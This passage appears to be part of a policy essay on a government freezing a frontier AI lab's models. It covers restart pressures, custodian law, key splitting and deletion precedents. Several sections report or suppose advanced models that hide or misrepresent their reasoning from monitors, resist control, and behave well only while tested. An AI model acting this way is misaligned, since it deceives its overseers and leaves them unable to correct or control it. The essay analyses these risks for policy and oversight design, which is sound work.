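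Creditors and shareholders would need the lab to restart something close to a service open to the public, because only paying customers on a large scale would bring in enough money to matter. An intelligence agency could be satisfied with models running on a few servers. The economic pressure would therefore be conspicuous, and everyone would see whether it had succeeded, while the security pressure might succeed without anyone outside the government knowing.

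### Why the pressure might fail

The most obvious reason to leave a model off is the danger that led to the freeze. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

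If the people who built a model thought it unsafe, a custodian could cite them in refusing to restart it. But the same report shows how easily people can fear a model and still want to use it. One option under debate was to keep the strongest models off the market and run them only inside the companies, which for a frozen lab would mean a restricted restart. An Anthropic spokesperson said, however, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

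Rival models would also reduce the need for a restart. During the February dispute, xAI's model Grok had already been approved for classified work, and an official told Semafor that other leading companies were close to their own agreements (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Most office work, and much intelligence analysis, can probably move to another model, though the switch would have drawbacks. But Axios' source said Claude was ahead in several military applications, including offensive hacking. A rival model is a poor substitute when the agency wants an ability in which the frozen model is unusually strong.

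The pressure to restart the models would usually be greatest in the first months, because the weights lose value as other labs improve. jhallard estimates that a model handed to the government would no longer be among the best within a quarter, and might be well behind its competitors within a year. A later restart would bring less benefit, but it might also look less dangerous, because other companies would be selling models with similar abilities.

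A custodian would also lose people. AI researchers are in demand, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and care a great deal about what they work on. Those who left would take unwritten knowledge with them, such as why an earlier training run failed or which results to distrust. Their departure would seriously hinder further training but would do less to prevent restricted use, which mainly needs engineers who can keep the existing programs running.

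Finally, officials may resist a restart because they fear blame. If a custodian restarts a model and it causes serious damage, everyone will know who made the decision. The losses from leaving it off are spread over many customers and investors, and it is hard to prove what the model would have achieved. After a major cyberattack, officials could instead fear blame for leaving the model off, because critics would ask why the government hadn't used its best defensive tool.

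Inaction would also keep a frozen lab's models off, just as it has helped keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in custody for 18 years. The custodian would not have to operate the business to preserve its main asset, the model weights, because storing them costs almost nothing. The trustee of Gazprom Germania, by contrast, had customers to supply every day.

### Would government control speed up AI development?

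Writers disagree about what a government could achieve if it resumed training at a lab instead of only running the existing models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected rapid progress. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would bring the leading researchers together in a national effort like the Manhattan Project and build an enormous computing cluster at record speed.

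A government has tools that a private company lacks. The Cairo Review describes a stage of state control in which officials direct computing capacity and give chosen labs priority for chips and electricity. jhallard thinks a government could even seize working data centers and transfer them to a more cooperative lab within weeks, if that lab could use them.

But jhallard expects coercion to slow a lab down. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government forces a lab to retrain its model without certain safeguards. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key researchers leave within a month, which forces reorganizations. Investors become nervous, the lab struggles to pay for its chips, and the government guarantees its debts. Classified work then divides staff with security clearances from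 those without. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer among the leaders.

The scenario is invented, as jhallard says, and it assumes a lab whose staff object to what the government wants. Its main real-world support is Meta, which hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the best American labs by early 2026. Meta's case shows that money and talent are not always enough, but it is weak evidence about government control. The Cairo Review similarly argues that in China, where the state has far more power over companies, a nationalized lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to state computers.

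For a frozen lab, the slower forecast is more convincing, because the lab would already have lost months of work and probably many of its researchers. But labs increasingly rely on their own models to write software and assist with research, so a custodian short of researchers might want to use the frozen model to help train its successor. The better the model was at AI research, the fewer people the custodian would need to replace.

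### How the reason for the freeze changes the pressure

A government might freeze a lab's models because the lab had run out of money, someone had breached its security, or a model had resisted human control. The pressure to restart the models would be strongest after an insolvency, when almost everyone involved would want a restart and few would have grounds to object.

| Reason for the freeze | Who would press hardest | Restart they would want | Main obstacle |
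|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Creditors, customers, the treasury | Public service | Finding the money to run it |
| Security breach | Security agencies, then customers | Restricted use, then public service | Proving that the lab has fixed the weakness |
| A model that resists control | Safety researchers, perhaps security agencies | Study, then restricted use | Nobody knows how to make it safe |

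Insolvency does not make a lab's models more dangerous. The custodian's duty to creditors would probably favor a restart, because a lab with working models and paying customers should sell for more than its files alone. The Treasury kept Northern Rock lending on a small scale for a similar reason. A restart would be an ordinary part of the firm's recovery, and opposing it would make sense only if the models had some other problem.

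A lab can often repair the damage from a security breach. If intruders entered its network, engineers can close the gap, and the remaining question is whether the repair is good enough. Officials accepted a repair of this kind when they dropped the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If thieves have copied the weights, freezing the original does not stop them from running their copy. Security agencies would then have a strong argument for restricted use of the original, to learn what the stolen model could do and how to defend against it. That argument does not justify reopening the model to the public, which would give other attackers the same help the thieves already have.

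If the model itself resists control, the economic pressure should be weakest. Few companies would want to give such a model access to their systems, and no official would want to be responsible for selling it. But an intelligence agency might value the abilities that make the model hard to control, such as finding weaknesses in software and concealing its intentions, and might believe it could manage a risk that the lab could not.

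Safety researchers would have the best case for a restart. They can examine the weights without running the model, but they cannot learn much about how it behaves or test a remedy unless they switch it on. A few isolated servers would be enough for this work. The results would be hard to judge, because a model that hides its reasoning from monitors might behave well only while researchers are testing it. Officials who wanted to use the model could then cite a successful test, even though the researchers who ran it might not know whether the result was reliable.

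## What could hold a custodian to a freeze?

If the president and Congress both wanted a restart, only destroying the weights could hold a custodian to a freeze, and even then the government could pay to train a new model. Weaker safeguards could still stop an agency or a president from acting alone, or make a secret restart harder. Most of them depend on one another. For example, a strict mandate does little if the president can fire the person who has to follow it.

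### A mandate not to use the models

The law that establishes the custody could make it the custodian's aim to keep the weights unused. The custodian would keep them secure, would not run, train or copy them, and would not let anyone else do so. The law should contain no general phrase about the public interest, because in *Collins v. Yellen* the words "or the Agency" let FHFA put other interests ahead of the firms it held.

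Congress could also copy the provision in the FDIC's least-cost rule that prevents other laws from overriding the rule unless they refer to it directly. Officials could then not rely on the Defense Production Act to override the freeze, and a president would have to claim a power that comes from the Constitution itself. President Truman claimed such a power in 1952 when he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

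Officials would probably try to get around the definition of use. They could call a restart a test, train a new model on the frozen model's earlier answers, or build a successor from the lab's code and data. The mandate would have to cover derived models as well as the original weights. It would also need an exception for safety research, but officials could stretch that exception, as they did the FDIC's exception for systemic risk.

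### A custodian the president cannot dismiss

President Trump could dismiss the FHFA director at will, and the director quickly cleared the way for Trump's bond purchases. Protecting the custodian from at-will dismissal would address that weakness, but the Supreme Court has sharply limited Congress's power to do so.

The main ruling since *Collins* is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Court ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026. It extended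 the principle it had applied in *Collins* to an agency run by one person to one run by a board, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The FTC uses this power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Under the majority's view, a public custodian who keeps a private lab closed by force of law would almost certainly be using executive power.

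On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 after FHFA's director accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court let her stay because Trump had not shown her the evidence and given her a chance to answer it. It also found the governors' protection from dismissal constitutional, reasoning that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of two early national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, that presidents did not control. A custodian of AI models could not claim a similar history.

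Congress still has two untested options for protecting a custodian from dismissal. The first relies on the Supreme Court not having ruled on bodies that hold no executive power, such as the Boy Scouts, which Congress chartered and the Court gave as an example. If a lab gave up its weights voluntarily, or the government bought them, Congress might charter a private nonprofit to hold them in trust. Its trustees might be safe from dismissal, but they would still have to obey a valid order to hand over the weights. The second option is to have judges choose the custodian, who might then have more protection because the Court also left open whether a president can directly remove a lesser official appointed by a court.

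Voting rules are a safer choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a board acts. Suppose four members of a five-member board must agree to release a model, and three support the president. The president could dismiss the other two. If the law sets the threshold as a share of sitting members, the remaining three can then release the model. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, they must wait for the Senate to confirm a fourth member who agrees with them.

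Such voting rules can leave an agency unable to act. That is a serious drawback for most agencies, but a custodian of frozen models that couldn't act would keep them off. The rules would offer little protection, however, if the Senate quickly confirmed whomever the president chose.

### Promises to an outside body or another state

The European Commission's conditions helped keep Bradford & Bingley closed to new lending. An American custodian answers to no equivalent body, so a similar constraint would require the United States to make a binding promise to another country or an international organization.

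The partner would need a way to check that the models stayed off. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. One is a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements, perhaps through controls built into AI chips. Such methods would be much more useful against large training runs than against a restart on two servers. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had opened a sealed storage device, but they couldn't rule out that someone had copied the files before it was sealed.

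The partner might also agree to a restart. An ally that wanted help with its own cyber defenses could accept new terms, as the European Commission did for Northern Rock. A rival would be less willing to agree, but a president might find it easier to break a promise to a rival.

### Money that does not come from the models

The profits of the two mortgage companies gave the Treasury a reason to keep them operating, and in 2011 Congress used a charge on their loans to pay for a tax cut. A custodian who relied on a lab's revenue would have a similar reason to restart its models.

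Congress could avoid this by having a separate body, with its own money, hold the weights while a receiver sold or closed the rest of the lab. That body would need only secure storage, guards and a small staff. If that cost $20 million a year, a fund of $500 million earning 4 percent could pay for it indefinitely, leaving inflation aside. Anthropic took in about $500 million in revenue every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

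Separation would also break up the staff and computing contracts needed for a public restart. But an intelligence agency could bring its own servers and engineers, so its restart would not depend on the custodian's budget. The lab's creditors would object to losing its most valuable asset and might demand payment for it.

### Who should judge whether a model is ready?

In June 2026 officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a published standard for stopping or restoring them. Adam Gleave, head of the safety research group FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI did not want AI companies to regulate themselves, and the same principle would stop an intelligence agency from judging a model it wanted to use.

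A law could set the tests for release on the first day of a freeze, before anyone had a particular use to defend. It should also specify how to score them, since the Treasury and FHFA drew opposite conclusions from the same model in 2012. For a frozen AI model, the tests might measure how often it disobeys instructions, hides its reasoning or gets past its safeguards, with a pass mark for each.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject important steps. Before each stage, the project would have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not also measure them. Staff could raise objections through a protected channel, and those objections would have to be resolved.

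After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss a board that made binding decisions. A panel that only investigated and published its findings would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, but the custodian could ignore it. Congress could try to give the panel's findings binding force by banning any release until the panel reported that the model had passed, but a court might then decide that the panel was using executive power.

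Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research center at Georgetown University, told Axios that companies are under heavy pressure to finish any test that holds up a release. She would rather assess their most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. For a frozen lab, testing on fixed dates would keep an agency with an urgent request from rushing the tests. But each test means running the model, so the testers would need isolated computers and close supervision, as they would for a small restart.

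### Deadlines, reports and courts

The lack of a deadline has helped prolong FHFA's custody of the mortgage companies, but a deadline on a freeze would make the models available if Congress did nothing. Renewal can fail, as it did for the two early national banks. Congress let the first one's charter expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the second's in 1832. Deadlines should therefore apply to exceptions to the freeze. Permission to study a model might last 30 days, and the researchers would then have to stop unless the custodian renewed it.

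The custodian should also tell Congress before any use of the models. Notice within three days, as the FDIC's emergency exception requires, would come too late to stop someone from copying the weights. An agency could avoid public debate by classifying the notice and showing it to only a few members.

Congress cannot give itself the power to block a restart without passing a new law. It had written such powers, called legislative vetoes, into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years before the Supreme Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress could instead ban any restart until it passed a law allowing one. Officials would then need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

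Courts could enforce a ban if Congress left out the kind of clause that protected FHFA from lawsuits and if someone with the right to sue came forward. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court let the shareholders bring their case because they claimed to have lost money. A restart would usually make a lab's owners richer, so they would have no such loss to claim. A member of the public who feared the model would struggle to show the personal harm that federal courts require.

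A contract might help. The custodian could promise to pay an outside organization to monitor the freeze, with the payments ending at any restart. The organization would lose money if the models were restarted, which might give it the right to sue. But a lawsuit would still depend on someone finding out about the restart.

### Dividing the keys

Encryption could back the rule against a restart with a physical obstacle. A computer would scramble the weights using a long random number called a key, and nobody could run the model without the key to unscramble them. The custodian could divide the key so that several people had to agree before anyone could use it.

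In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the point where x is 1 and y is 10, the second gets (2, 13), and the third gets (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and the key is the value of y where x is 0. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can lead to any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. If three holders must agree, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

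A court, Congress's auditors, a safety institute, a foreign government and the custodian could each hold a share. If a restart requires k of n holders, n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With five holders and four needed, any two can block a restart, but losing two shares would also make the weights permanently unusable. Making a restart easier to block therefore also makes it easier to destroy the weights by accident.

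Commerce Secretary Lutnick could reverse the June controls alone. Dividing the keys among several holders would keep any one official from reversing a freeze that way. A president could pressure holders inside the government, so courts, Congress or foreign holders would need enough of the key shares to prevent a restart without them. A foreign holder would let its country block a restart without having to detect it first.

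The method has two serious gaps. First, encrypting one copy does not secure copies that the lab's staff, a cloud company, an agency or a thief already has. Second, once the holders approve a restart, the computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies the decrypted weights no longer needs the key. The holders would have to supervise every approved study and make sure the researchers erased the decrypted copy afterward.

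### Deleting the weights

The FTC has already made companies destroy AI models, though for a different reason. In a 2019 case, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had improperly collected Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

The clearest precedent is Everalbum, a photo app. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and, within 90 days, the models it had built from users' pictures. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology reported that in earlier cases Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but kept their algorithms, and that FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction".

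The FTC later ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from images its face-recognition system had collected, and to direct outside companies to delete theirs (FTC). Deletion can also come very late. Clarifai, a face-recognition company, received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. In April 2026 it told the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

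In all these cases the FTC objected to how companies had obtained or used people's data. It did not find that the models were too dangerous to exist, so the cases give a custodian no general power to destroy a dangerous model. Their wording is still useful, because a freeze that covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the frozen one would apply to successors trained on the frozen model's answers.

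The FTC may also be moving away from deletion orders. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see them as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency can reopen a final order when the public interest or new circumstances justify it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr on the grounds that the order burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The FTC can withdraw a deletion order in the same way, but it cannot restore a model once every copy has been deleted.

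The main attraction of deleting the model is that it would make a freeze harder to reverse. A government that kept the lab's data, code and researchers could still train a replacement, but that would cost far more, and be much harder to hide, than loading a file onto two servers. The custodian would first have to find every copy, including backups and any that agencies had received. A government that wanted the option of ending the freeze could secretly keep a copy.

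Deletion also has costs:

- **Evidence.** Investigators might need the model to find out why it behaved dangerously, and courts might need it to decide who was responsible. Saved tests and records would preserve only the answers to questions that somebody had already asked.
- **Safety research.** Researchers would lose a real example of the problem they were trying to solve. If the lab kept its methods, somebody might later build a similar model without knowing how the first one had failed.
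- **Defense.** Defenders could no longer use the model to study a stolen copy or to find software flaws.
- **Compensation.** The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A lab's owners would argue that its models made up much of the company's value.

The government could answer the owners by citing a 1952 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had destroyed in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A court might accept a similar argument about a model that was out of control, but the argument would be harder to make after an insolvency, when the model might be no more dangerous than competing models.

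Waiting would reduce some of these drawbacks. After a year of supervised study, researchers would have learned more from the model, and better models would probably be on sale. The owners' claim might be smaller too, unless a court decided that the government had taken their property on the first day of the freeze. But a longer wait would also give officials more time to ask for a restart.

### The case for leaving the custodian some discretion

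Nobody can list in advance every good reason to restart a model. Researchers might find a reliable way to control it. Stopping a cyberattack might require an ability that no other model has, or competitors might release models so similar that the freeze no longer protected anyone. A custodian bound by a strict rule would have to keep the model off in each case. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that the leaders of a government AI project should stay free to stop racing if they find they cannot race safely. Experts disagree about how hard it will be to control advanced AI, and that uncertainty is a reason to avoid permanent decisions in either direction.

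Discretion made most of the earlier repurposing possible, from Northern Rock's return to lending to the profit sweep. It also allowed DeMarco to refuse debt forgiveness, so it does not always favor the government. But a freeze lasts only as long as every custodian keeps refusing to restart the lab. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that a custodian would agree, the freeze would have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years.

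The law could let the custodian recommend a restart but leave the decision to Congress or the key holders. Before they decided, the custodian would publish its reasons and outside testers would check the model. This would be slow in an emergency, so Congress could allow a faster route for defensive use, with a short time limit and supervision by the key holders. Officials would then have a reason to describe other uses as defensive. The custodian could reasonably have more freedom over small safety studies, where a delay could mean losing knowledge and the public would never have access to the model.

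### What a later Congress could change

Congress can rewrite any mandate it wrote. It added to FHFA's duties after the government seized the mortgage companies, and a later Congress could just as lawfully remove the ban on using frozen models. Officials would have to make their case to both chambers, which would give opponents time to respond unless the change was hidden in a larger bill.

The strictest terms of a freeze have to be in the first law, because the president's veto makes a freeze easier to weaken than to strengthen. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from a president, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a president wanted a restart, Congress could repeal the freeze with ordinary majorities, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to close a loophole over a veto.

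Congress has less control over physical safeguards. It can order an American key holder to cooperate, but it cannot compel a foreign government to hand over its share of the key.
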